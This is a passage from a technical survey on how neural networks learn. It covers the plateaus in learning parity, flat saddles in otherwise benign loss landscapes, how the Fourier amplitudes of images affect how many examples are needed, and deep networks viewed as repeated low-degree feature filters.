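A simpler model explains the long plateau. It multiplies k linear functions of separate groups of bits, with one relevant bit in each group. If the weights start equal, every relevant weight obeys dw/dt = w^(k−1), the same equation that the overlap obeys in a single-index model. For k ≥ 3 and large n, gradient flow spends almost all its time with an error of at least 49%, while the relevant weights steadily grow.

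Researchers don't yet know exactly how much training general networks need. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that fully connected networks need at least about n^(k−1) online steps for k ≥ 2, but researchers have proved this only under specific assumptions.

### Hard problems without bad local minima

Parity also shows that a benign loss landscape does not guarantee fast learning. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs along a tree through maps that are linear in each argument. These networks can represent every parity. The paper proves that, for any target the network can represent, a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function. Gradient flow preserves this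 smallest-norm property. Yet gradient descent cannot learn the whole class of parities in polynomially many steps.

They suggest that very flat saddles cause the difficulty. For the parity of all n bits, they examine a point where the network outputs ½ for both answers, whatever the input. Moving a small distance r from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 64 bits and r = 0.1, that is 10⁻³³ times the constant. But no theorem shows that training passes near this saddle. The hardness result also concerns parities of an unknown subset of the bits, whereas this target is a single function. The flat saddle is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the slow learning.

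### Image-like data

Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction are a poor model of photographs, whose low frequencies are much stronger than their high ones. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) split images into waves whose amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels and whose phases encode edges and other higher-order structure. In their model, a single neuron with an even activation learns to distinguish Gaussian noise from inputs in which only the phase of one frequency has been altered.

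If all frequencies are equally strong, the information exponent is 4. For patches with N pixels, online SGD then fails with far fewer than N³ examples and succeeds with somewhat more than N³(log N)². For patches of 16 × 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million.

Uneven amplitudes can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, even if the amplitudes are the same in both classes. The informative part of the loss is proportional to λ²m⁴, where λ is the variance at the altered frequency. At a random start m⁴ is about 1/N², but if λ is about √N, the product is about 1/N, as it would be with an exponent of 2. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples then grows only slightly faster than N, but they did not compute one of the noise terms that a proof would need.

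Their experiments test the effect on real images. Two-layer networks learned to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace. Setting all amplitudes to 1 delayed learning considerably. Learning was faster when the lace patches were instead given the amplitudes of the cotton patches, even though only the phases then distinguished the classes. Class information in the amplitudes therefore cannot explain this speed-up. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but they do not measure how much harder learning becomes as N grows.

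### Deeper networks as repeated filters

Deeper networks can apply the same kind of search to features they have already learned. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, derive a simplified procedure from training one layer at a time, with very small starting weights that are smaller still in later layers. For the current features z and centred labels y, it computes

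C = average of y·zzᵀ

and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, along with the direction that correlates linearly with the label. It then passes the selected features through random nonlinear units and repeats the procedure on the result. For Gaussian inputs, C in the first layer equals, on average, the matrix H from the one-step method above.

A new feature emerges when its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise. Depth helps if each layer makes such a correlation available to the next. In one solvable model, the label depends on a quadratic function of √d hidden features, which are themselves quadratic in d Gaussian inputs. The filter needs about d^2.5 examples (100,000 for d = 100), while a fixed kernel needs at least d⁴ (100 million). In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell when the number of examples was close to the predicted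 value.

Depth does not help with every function. For y = x₁x₂x₃, the linear correlation and every entry of C average zero, so the first layer has no direction to select.

Dandi and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles. Individual eigenvectors became stable near the predicted sample sizes, but this tests only the filter, not a trained network, so they also compared the filter with gradient descent. When they trained a network layer by layer, each layer's leading features moved towards those the filter selects, but these clear stages disappeared when they trained all layers together. The comparison is lenient because it measures how much of an eight-dimensional subspace lies inside one with 20 to 80 dimensions. The filter matched gradient descent early in training and on small datasets, but gradient descent did better with longer training on more data.
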